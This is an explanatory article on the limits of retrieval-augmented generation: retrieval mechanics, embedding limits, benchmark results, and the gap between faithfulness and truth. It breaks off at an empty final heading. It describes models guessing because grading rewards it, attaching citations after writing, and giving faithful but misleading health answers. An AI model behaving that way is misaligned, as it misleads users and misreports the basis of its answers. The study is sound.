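# Limits of retrieval-augmented generation for factual accuracy and normative judgement

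## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what it was meant to fix

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. On its own, it answers from trained-in knowledge, which is whatever it can state without looking anything up. RAG adds a retriever, which searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and returns the passages it ranks highest. The corpus might be a law firm's private files, Wikipedia, or the open web. The language model that writes the answer is called the generator.

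Search assistants such as Perplexity work this way and usually link individual sentences to their sources. Readers can follow a link to check a claim, but the linked document may itself be wrong, and on moral or political questions people may not agree on what would make it right.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. The system it describes is tiny by today's standards, but current products still use most of its parts.

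### One question through the pipeline

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of how old George Harrison of the Beatles was when his first solo album came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of the album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968), but not his age. To answer the question, a RAG system has to find this paragraph among millions and then work out his age from the two dates.

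Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million separate chunks of 100 words each. Cutting by word count ignores meaning. If a cut falls in the middle of the Harrison paragraph, the second passage opens with "His debut solo album" and contains neither a name nor a birth date, and neither passage alone answers the question.

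A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The 2020 system had one encoder for passages and another for questions, both built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Training on questions with known answers moves a question's vector closer to the vectors of passages that contain the answer. The system computes the passage vectors once and stores them in an index, then computes each question's vector when the question arrives.

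To rank passages, the retriever takes the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the question came out as (2, 1). A passage at (3, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and a passage at (1, 2) would score 4. Lewis and colleagues turned these scores into weights by the rule

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x)),

where x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors. If those two passages were the whole corpus, the first would get about 95 percent of the weight. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question, and it is still in use. Neither score has a term for truth. A page with the wrong release date would rank about as high as the Wikipedia paragraph if the wording were otherwise the same.

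The top k passages go to the generator, with k set to 5 or 10 during training in the 2020 system. That system's generator read the question together with each passage separately, and one version then combined the results according to the retriever's weights:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z),

where y is the answer and the sum runs over the top k passages. The simpler arrangement, now standard, is to paste the passages one after another into the prompt along with the question. As Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, point out, this works even with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's programming interface.

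The generator then writes the answer by predicting each word from everything in the prompt, while still drawing on what it learned in training. In Lewis and colleagues' example of a quiz clue about Hemingway, the retrieved passage mattered for the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after the first word the generator could finish the title without it. A RAG answer therefore blends both sources, and readers can't tell from the text alone which words came from the passages and which from training.

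Systems differ in how they produce citations. In an example from *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan. The attached citation holds the address and title of a Wikipedia article and an excerpt of at most 150 characters. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the article to check the town. The cited passage also may not be where the claim came from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes models that write the answer first and then attach whichever passage looks close enough.

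### Agents that search more than once

Hagen, Mothe and colleagues call the single-pass design "naive" RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 seminar of search and language researchers. The design's weakness is that the system picks its passages before it starts writing, using only the user's phrasing, and doesn't search again if the results are poor.

Current agents put the search inside a loop. *SoK*, a survey of such systems by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), formalises this loop using a working memory that starts with the question. At each step, the model uses the memory to choose whether to search, reason, call another tool or stop. Search results go into the memory, so the next query can build on them. When the model stops, it writes the answer from everything it has gathered. On the Harrison question, a first search might find the album's title,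 and a second might use that title to find the release date.

Agents also read more than the few lines that a search engine shows under each result. According to OpenAI's documentation, its web search can run a search, open a page, and find text within a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026) explains that an agent that only searches has to reason from incomplete snippets, while one that also opens pages and looks for a particular string can locate the evidence itself. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) instructs its agent to start with a short keyword query, look through the ranking before rewriting the query, read promising documents from the top, search again only when it has a new clue, and stop once the evidence is sufficient.

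The number of searches depends on the question. Anthropic estimates that finding a single fact takes one to three searches and comparing several things takes ten or more. Comparing labour markets across American states, an example from *OpenSaC* (2026), means finding several data series, checking that they define unemployment the same way and matching them by month. Microsoft still offers the one-pass method alongside agentic search and a slower "deep research" mode, and recommends it for quick lookups.

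These agents often consult more pages than they cite, and OpenAI provides the full list separately from the inline citations. An agent may also answer without searching. According to Anthropic, Claude answers directly when a request draws on established facts, so an uncited sentence from an assistant with web access can come solely from what the model learned in training.

### The original case for retrieval

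Lewis and colleagues set out to address problems with the knowledge a model acquires in training. This knowledge is hard to expand or revise, and users cannot easily trace a statement to its source. Models also "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent statements that nothing supports. Es and colleagues add that models lack information about events after their training, and that even large models are poor at memorising facts that appear only rarely in the training text.

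Retrieval moves some of that knowledge out of the model and into documents. To test whether updating the documents would update the answers, Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The answers tended to match the index in use, with no retraining. Because the documents are ordinary text, people can also read them and correct errors, and later answers can draw on the corrections.

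This case for retrieval is strong, and it still holds for larger models, because prices, laws and office-holders keep changing after training ends. Retrieval also lets operators control which sources a model draws on, which they can't do to the same degree with what it learned in training. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to as many as 100 web domains, and one of its examples limits a question about a diabetes drug to medical databases and public health agencies. A hospital can similarly decide which documents its assistant searches.

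Being able to check an answer against its source is probably the most valuable part of retrieval-augmented generation. A patient reader can, at least in principle, trace the answer instead of taking it on trust. How much this helps depends on the source, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia, or any other external source, would probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

### Supported and correct

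A claim is *supported* if the retrieved or cited text backs it and *correct* if it is true, and it can be either one without the other. The two are easy to confuse. Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare the factuality of generated text, but defined factuality as whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement, which is closer to support than to correctness.

Rashkin and colleagues test whether a passage P supports a claim by putting "According to P" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The reader may do a little reasoning. "According to the paragraph, George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released" passes, although it takes subtraction and the assumption that "his" in the passage refers to Harrison. They deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is factual, which they say would need a separate measure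 of the source's quality.

All four combinations can occur.

| Claim in the answer | Cited text | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | The Wikipedia paragraph with both dates | Yes | Yes |
| Pedro Pablo Kuczynski is president of Peru (answer given in December 2018) | A Wikipedia article from December 2016, when he was | Yes | No |
| Harrison was born in Liverpool | The same Harrison paragraph, which gives no birthplace | No | Yes |
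| Harrison was 30 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | The same Harrison paragraph | No | No |

A reader who follows the link in the Peru case will find the error confirmed. An out-of-date page is only one of several reasons a claim can be wrong even though its source supports it. With the Liverpool claim, a careful reader may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the system made up something that is true.

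### Faithfulness and recall at k

Answers usually contain more than one claim, so researchers score them in pieces. Es and colleagues do it in two steps. A language model first breaks the answer into short statements, or atomic claims, each small enough to check by itself. The model then goes through them and gives a yes or no on whether the retrieved text supports each one. A language model in this grading role is a model judge. The score, which they call faithfulness, is

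F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of claims in the answer and |V| the number that the judge finds supported.

Suppose the system answers that Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, that it came out in November 1968, that he was 25, and that he was living in Surrey at the time. The paragraph supports the first three claims but doesn't mention where he lived, so faithfulness is 3/4, even though all four claims are correct. The outdated answer about Peru scores 1 because its source supports its only claim.

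Papers do not always use "faithfulness" to measure the same thing. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, use the same kind of fraction but check the claims against a source chosen by the evaluator, such as Wikipedia, instead of the retrieved text. Some software counts a claim as faithful unless the text contradicts it, so an answer written with no retrieved text scores close to perfect, as *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document when it wrote the claim. Comparing the claim with the document cannot show whether it did. Below, faithfulness means the share of an answer's atomic claims that are supported, unless otherwise noted.

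Min and colleagues state explicitly that such a fraction assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given claim, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They tested their measure on biographies because biographies come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. They also warn that the score ignores omissions, so a system can raise it by saying less.

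Recall at k measures the retriever. It is the share of the relevant passages in the corpus that appear in the top k results. If four passages bear on a question and three are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 3/4. Many question-answering studies use a looser version, the share of questions for which at least one relevant passage is in the top k. This version can overstate retrieval performance. If Harrison's birth date and the album's release date are in different passages, finding either one counts as a success, but the generator can't work out his age from only one of them. Both versions also depend on someone deciding beforehand which passages are relevant.

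### Descriptive and normative claims

The claims discussed so far have been *descriptive*, meaning they are about how things are. A *normative* claim is about what is good, right or ought to be done. For example, the claim that a country's law taxes inheritances above one million at 40 percent is descriptive, and retrieving the statute is enough to check it. The claim that this tax is unfair is normative. The claim that most voters think the tax is unfair is descriptive, because it reports what people value, and a good poll could show whether it is true.

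Support works the same way for both kinds. If a newspaper editorial condemns the tax, then "according to the editorial, the inheritance tax is unfair" passes the test that Rashkin and colleagues propose, and a system that cites the editorial for the claim counts as fully faithful. Moral rules are also text, so a system can retrieve them too. Correctness is much harder to define here. Whether the tax is fair is a *contested question*, meaning that informed people disagree about it even when they share the same facts. A document or an answer can take a *stance* on such a question (for, against or neutral), and the corpus will usually contain documents with opposing stances.

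Removing an attribution can turn a descriptive claim into a normative one. The errors that Min and colleagues collected from Perplexity include a sentence predicting that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as those of the characters he played. The words come from a tribute by Steve Rose in the *Guardian*, which Wikipedia quotes and attributes to him. Perplexity's answer repeated the praise without the attribution. Anyone can check the *Guardian* to see whether Rose called Boseman's achievements heroic, but saying that they were heroic is a judgement on Boseman's life.

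## What a source can guarantee in theory

A source entails a claim if the claim cannot be false when the source is true. So if a source is true on the point in question and entails a claim, the claim is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph has both dates right, then George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, whichever model did the subtraction. Better models cannot change this guarantee, because it is a matter of logic, but they can change how often it applies.

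For the guarantee to reach a user, five conditions have to hold:

1. The evidence exists in the corpus. Some facts, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public, may be in no document at all.
2. The retriever returns it, in full if it is spread over several passages.
3. The evidence is true and current. The old article on Peru's president fails this condition.
4. The generator follows it. The model has to write its answer from the passage instead of from a conflicting memory, and it has to get any reasoning right. A system can find both of Harrison's dates and still subtract badly.
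5. The citation is attached to the right claim.

An answer with a misplaced citation may still be true, but the reader can't use the citation to check it because the linked passage is about something else.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how quickly the conditions add up. Suppose the retriever returns a passage that answers the question 90 percent of the time, which covers both the evidence existing and the retriever finding it. Suppose such passages are true 95 percent of the time, and the generator follows them 90 percent of the time. If these are independent, the guarantee covers

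0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

of the answers. No step fails more than one time in ten, yet almost a quarter of the answers fall outside the guarantee.

Those answers aren't all wrong. The model may know the fact from training, or guess well. If it is right 40 percent of the time in these cases, overall accuracy is

0.77 + 0.23 × 0.40 ≈ 0.86.

Support doesn't depend on the passage being true, so the share of supported answers is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. This is lower than accuracy because the model gets a fair number of answers right that no retrieved passage supports, such as the claim that Harrison was born in Liverpool. These outnumber the 4 percent of answers that faithfully repeat a false passage. If a weaker model were right less than about 18 percent of the time outside the guarantee, its accuracy would be lower than its support.

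A developer who switches to a model with better knowledge from training may see test accuracy rise while retrieval quality stays the same. Readers can't verify the extra correct answers from the citations.

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. On an obscure subject, the corpus holds fewer relevant pages and the model has also learned less in training, so the 40 percent is likely to shrink where it is most needed. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer contains five claims, each with an independent 0.86 chance of being correct, all five will be correct slightly less than half the time.

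### What a single vector can't retrieve

The retrieval condition has its own mathematical limit. The encoders described above compress each passage into one vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that retrieval with vectors of a given length can't satisfy every possible request.

The smallest example has three passages, each with a vector of one entry. The passage with Harrison's birth date has the value 1, the one about his garden 2, and the one with the album's release date 3. The query is also a single number, q, so the passages' inner products with it are q, 2q and 3q. If q is positive, the release date ranks first and the garden second. If q is negative, the birth date ranks first and the garden is again second. No value of q puts both dates in the top two, so training a better query encoder won't help.

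A second entry solves this case. If the three passages are spaced evenly around a circle, a query pointing between any two of them returns that pair. Adding a fourth passage to the circle brings the problem back, because a query can return two neighbours but never two passages separated by another passage in both directions.

Weller and colleagues' general result concerns n documents and every possible group of k of them. They ask for a query that puts exactly that group at the top, for each group. They also ask for a margin. With all vectors of length 1, each document in the group has to outscore each document outside it by at least 2γ, since a tiny difference in score would not survive noisy text or the rounding of stored numbers. The number of entries d must then satisfy

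d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents.

The proof compares two different groups, S and T, using a document i that belongs only to S and a document j that belongs only to T. Document i must score at least 2γ above j for S's query, and j must score at least 2γ above i for T's query. This requires the two query vectors to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Each group needs its own query, so the same limit applies to the number of groups.

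With γ set to 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, the minimum numbers of entries are:

| Documents in the corpus | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Most web-scale search uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest research models use about 4,096. At these sizes, the bound rules out retrieving some very large groups of documents. It does not limit a system that fetches ten passages for its generator, because 90 entries would satisfy the bound even with ten billion documents.

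Weller and colleagues argue that real systems need far more than this minimum. To test the best case, they optimised the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 entries per vector, compared with the minimum of 4. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to such results, they estimated that vectors with 1,024 entries could no longer return every pair beyond about 4 million documents.

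Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same setup in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They prove that the number of entries needed for the largest possible margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so multiplying the size of the corpus adds only modestly to that number. This helps to explain why vectors with 768 entries can work well on some 20 million passages. Their experiments show that a different training objective finds workable vectors in much smaller dimensions, which suggests that part of the shortfall in the free-vector test came from the optimiser's objective. The extrapolated figures are therefore better read as describing one training method than as a ceiling on all methods.

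### The LIMIT test and the ways round it

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to measure how well real retrievers perform. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?" Each query has exactly two correct answers, both from the same pool of 46 people. The queries cover nearly every pair in that pool, so a retriever has to return many different combinations of the same few documents to do well.

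A child could do this task with enough time, but leading single-vector models struggled to reach 20 percent recall even when they returned 100 documents. When the corpus was reduced to the 46 relevant people, the best still placed fewer than 60 percent of the right documents in the top two results.

The theorem can't account for these scores, because good vectors exist and the encoders don't produce them. In the free-vector experiment, vectors with 12 entries were enough for the 46-person version, while the models that failed used vectors with up to 4,096.

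Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured this gap on 20 datasets. They froze the document vectors and solved directly for the best query vector for each question, which gives a score that a perfect query encoder could at least match. This score was above 95 percent recall on nearly every dataset. The main exception was a collection whose typical query has 529 relevant documents, and the theorem suggests that such large groups would be difficult to retrieve. Actual query encoders rarely passed 50 percent and often fell below 25, even after extra training on queries from the same dataset. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but scored 0.068 on new ones, although it had seen every relevant document during training.

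Wikum and colleagues also construct a retrieval task that a small neural network could perform perfectly but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn. Good document vectors therefore don't guarantee that anyone can train an encoder to use them, though the result doesn't show that ordinary questions are hard in the same way.

There are several ways round the problem, each with a cost:

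- **Keyword search.** BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, because the word in the query also appears in the right documents. It amounts to a vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46-person version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, against 39 percent for one of the neural models.
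- **Multi-vector models.** These keep a vector for each word or piece of a word and match the query's vectors against the document's. An off-the-shelf model of this kind did much better on LIMIT than the single-vector models but was far from solving it. After further training by Wikum and colleagues, the same model reached 0.998 on new queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) backs this up with a constructed family of tasks on which single vectors need exponentially many entries and multi-vector models do not. The cost is more storage and more computation per document.
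- **Reranking.** A slower model reads the query and the candidate documents together and reorders them. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it got every query right. But no one can afford to run such a model over a whole large corpus, so it works on whatever a faster retriever has already found and can't recover a document that the retriever missed.

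Agents can also search separately for each of Harrison's dates, so that no single query has to return both passages. This works when the agent can tell what the separate pieces are. It helps less with requests such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", an example Weller and colleagues take from an existing test, because the user wants a complete set and the agent may not notice that some novels are missing. The theorem proves that a given vector length makes some combinations impossible to retrieve with a single query, but it doesn't identify them in advance.

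### Why a system answers when search finds nothing

A retriever that returns the ten highest-scoring passages will do so even when nothing in the corpus is relevant to the question. The generator can then respond that nothing useful was found, or answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and grading both favour answering.

The training half of the argument is about the first stage, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that, roughly,

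error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging,

with correction terms that are small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things occur. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaning up the data wouldn't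 remove the problem.

Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so declining to answer never gives the best expected score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by these scores.

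Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

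Retrieval reduces how often a model has to guess, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces hallucination. Their point about grading still applies, because their proof does not depend on how a model reaches its answers. Whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, grading that counts only correct answers rewards a guess.

The invented system from the worked example shows the size of the effect. Compare it with a version that declines whenever it has no passage behind its answer:

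| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Declines without a passage | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The cautious version makes less than a third as many errors, but it would rank lower on a standard leaderboard. It still makes some errors because it cannot distinguish a false passage from a true one.

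As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so a model with a 40 percent chance of being right would score better on average by declining.

In a test on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered accuracy for all four models, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the precaution raised all four scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the precaution, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 or 9 points,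 so it would have done better to decline every question.

That last result bears on the common practice in retrieval systems of telling the model to say so if the passages don't contain the answer. This probably helps, but a model that overrates its own guesses will keep making them.

The argument shows which behaviour the scores reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, under the same leaderboards as other developers, so developers evidently have some room to resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom state how confident they want an answer to be. They reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make anything up, though few people would want to use it.

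### Accurate claims and misleading answers

The guarantee covers each claim separately, not what a reader concludes from several claims together. An answer can meet all five conditions in every sentence and still leave the reader with a false belief. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) make this case about health searches in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. They are concerned with answers that pass audits of search assistants, which count unsupported claims.

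One example is a search on whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer included a cited line explaining that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer coming back. The line is accurate about patients' reasons, but the source makes clear that the operation has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. A patient who reads only the answer could easily believe that the operation is better at preventing the cancer's return.

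Wong and colleagues tested how common this is with 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, 39 of which concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely regards as controversial. When the query was just the condition's name, both systems mentioned the controversy every time they answered. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, which assumes the condition exists, Google's answers mentioned the controversy 56 percent of the time and Perplexity's 69 percent, although the evidence about the condition was the same.

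The other queries concerned 28 medical procedures. Asking why a procedure is safe and asking why it is dangerous produced largely different sources. The team measured overlap as the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either, and got 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. At 0.16, two answers with ten sources each would share fewer than three. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it.

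Queries about complications mostly produced lists of complications. Only 4 percent of Google's answers and 5 percent of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often the complications occur, and only 6 and 10 percent, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits. Without this information, even a complete and fully cited list can make a routine biopsy sound alarming.

Some cases depend on a single word. One source described an increase in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3 to 11.6 percent as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The answer called it a "significant increase", which most readers will take to mean a large one. A search for the most common cancer among millennials returned cancers that are over-represented in that generation compared with others, rather than the ones its members get most often. Asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer,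 a system began with "yes" and described a slightly higher risk, without mentioning that the underlying studies had found an association but had not established a cause.

Other cases come from missing information about the source. Searches on whether a medication works drew on paid advertisements without labelling them as advertisements. An answer on medical treatment for transgender teenagers cited the American College of Pediatricians without identifying it as a socially conservative advocacy group. Readers may well mistake the group for the profession's main body.

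The researchers designed their queries to expose these behaviours, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary health searches go wrong. GPT-4o graded most of the answers, while people checked a sample and settled the doubtful cases. Both search products have since changed. The researchers analysed only the text of the answers, so the claim that patients come away misled rests on clinical experience and theories of communication. Still, the drop from 100 percent to 56 and 69 is hard to attribute to grading error, since the same judge graded the answers to both kinds of query.

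These answers are misleading because people assume, as they do in ordinary conversation, that a helpful speaker has included what matters, so they draw conclusions from what is left out. A doctor who answers a question about the symptoms of a disputed illness without mentioning the dispute implies that the illness is established. Faithfulness doesn't account for omissions, so an answer can be faithful and still mislead in this way. Answers to political questions can also mislead by presenting a one-sided selection of true evidence.

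Wong and colleagues propose systems that reason explicitly about communication, building on models from linguistics and cognitive science, in particular the Rational Speech Acts framework. This framework treats an utterance as an action by someone with beliefs and goals, and uses Bayesian reasoning to infer them. From a query about the symptoms of a disputed condition, such a system would infer that the person probably believes the condition is real and would want to know that doctors dispute it. It would infer what a source's author meant before extracting a sentence, and estimate how a patient is likely to interpret a draft answer before showing it. If the query were ambiguous, it could prompt the person to clarify. This is still a research programme. Wong and colleagues point to working systems in areas such as software debugging, but for medicine they would first need a scalable way to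 represent diseases, treatments and the questions people ask about them.

Wong and colleagues also consider two objections. One is that patients should get only links to trusted health sites, with no generated text. They agree that this would be better than the systems they tested, but point out that people are already turning to AI because many can't work through dense medical pages. The other objection is that a system should answer the question asked, because a patient looking up complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context can be patronising and get in the way. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, that health literacy doesn't fully protect against this, and that experts can use separate tools. The reply is reasonable for the typical patient, but it means the system has to guess what a stranger already knows from a query of four or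 five words, and a wrong guess could make it harder to find the one fact the person was looking for.

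## Controlled experiments on how models use retrieved text

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Working from memory, o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions on the SimpleQA test wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, gets 95.1 percent right with web search. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3 percent of the test is itself in error, so very little room for improvement remains. Because these are different models, comparing their scores doesn't cleanly measure what search adds. But Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model than o4-mini, still got only 71 percent right from memory.

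Retrieval-augmented models make many more errors on harder tests. Experimenters can control which text the model sees to separate the errors that come from poor searching from those that come from poor reading.

### Questions that take several searches

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of factual accuracy, which Google DeepMind (2025) launched with Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Two are relevant to retrieval. FACTS Search gives the model a search engine, and FACTS Grounding gives it a document. The other two test recall from training and answers to questions about images.

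FACTS Search has 1,884 questions. About half began as simple questions about obscure Wikipedia subjects, which the team made harder by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for "John Lennon". Another 356 chain facts from Google's database of people, places and works. For example, to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, the model has to identify the creator, list the films and compare their dates. A further 268 combine several Wikipedia articles, and people wrote the remaining 328 so that no single search would bring up the answer on the first page of results.

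Three people checked every reference answer. They kept a question only if they all agreed that the answer was the only correct one and was unlikely to change within five years. The team also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All models use the same search engine, Brave, so a model can't score higher just because its maker owns a better one.

The table gives results for five of the fifteen models, in percent. The share of wrong answers is 100 minus the other two shares.

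| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 31.7 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 searched about as often as Gemini 3 Pro but was wrong nearly three times as often, so the number of searches explains little of the difference in their error rates. What a model searches for and how it uses the results must matter more.

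Claude Opus 4.5 ranks below Grok 4 although it made about half as many errors, because the ranking gives no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues object to this incentive to guess, but it doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Gemini would stay ahead of Claude unless the penalty for each mistake exceeded about five and a half points, far more than most users would choose.

These results don't show how much the search engine contributed, because all fifteen models had one. The scores also can't be compared directly with those on the recall test, where Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6 percent, because that test uses different questions, and the team kept only those that five other models had all failed to answer from memory. The closest comparison is in a note about the questions with disguised names. Gemini models available when the team wrote those questions got 30 percent right without search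 and 38 percent with it. That gain is small for access to the whole web, which suggests that much of the later improvement came from models getting better at using search.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has already beaten the top scores in the table. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in March that it led with 85.56 percent on the search test and 78.93 percent on the recall test, against 83.8 and 76.4 percent for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then, so the scores in the table probably understate what current systems can do.

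They also don't estimate how often a search assistant is wrong in daily use, which requires audits of the products themselves. The questions are harder than most things people look up, because the team removed many of the easy ones. But they are easier in another way, because each has only one answer that three strangers could agree on.

### Answering from a document

FACTS Grounding removes the search step by giving the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one example, the document is a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40, and the user asks for a summary of three kinds of complications. The requests don't require mathematics or expert knowledge, so a careful reader should be able to satisfy nearly all of them.

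The scoring is stricter than the faithfulness fraction because a single unsupported claim fails the entire response. A response also fails if it doesn't adequately answer the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall. Failing such answers closes the loophole that Min and colleagues warned about.

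Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74.2 percent. GPT-5 scored 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1 and OpenAI's o3 36.2. The newer Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points on the search test but did worse here by more than the margin of error. So a model that is better at finding the right answer is not always better at keeping to a text.

These scores come from two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which grade every response. Cheng and colleagues compared both with human ratings of 320 responses. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages. People accepted 252 responses and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 that people rejected, but also 69 that people accepted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 33 and 42. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model, but it would have found no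 errors.

If the judges made mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model whose every response satisfied the human raters would score about 78. This figure is rough because the error rates surely differ between models. Still, it means that a score of 74.2 does not show that one response in four contains something made up. Judge error probably doesn't explain the wide gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but it might explain gaps of a few points.

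### Invented references and claims the reference does not back

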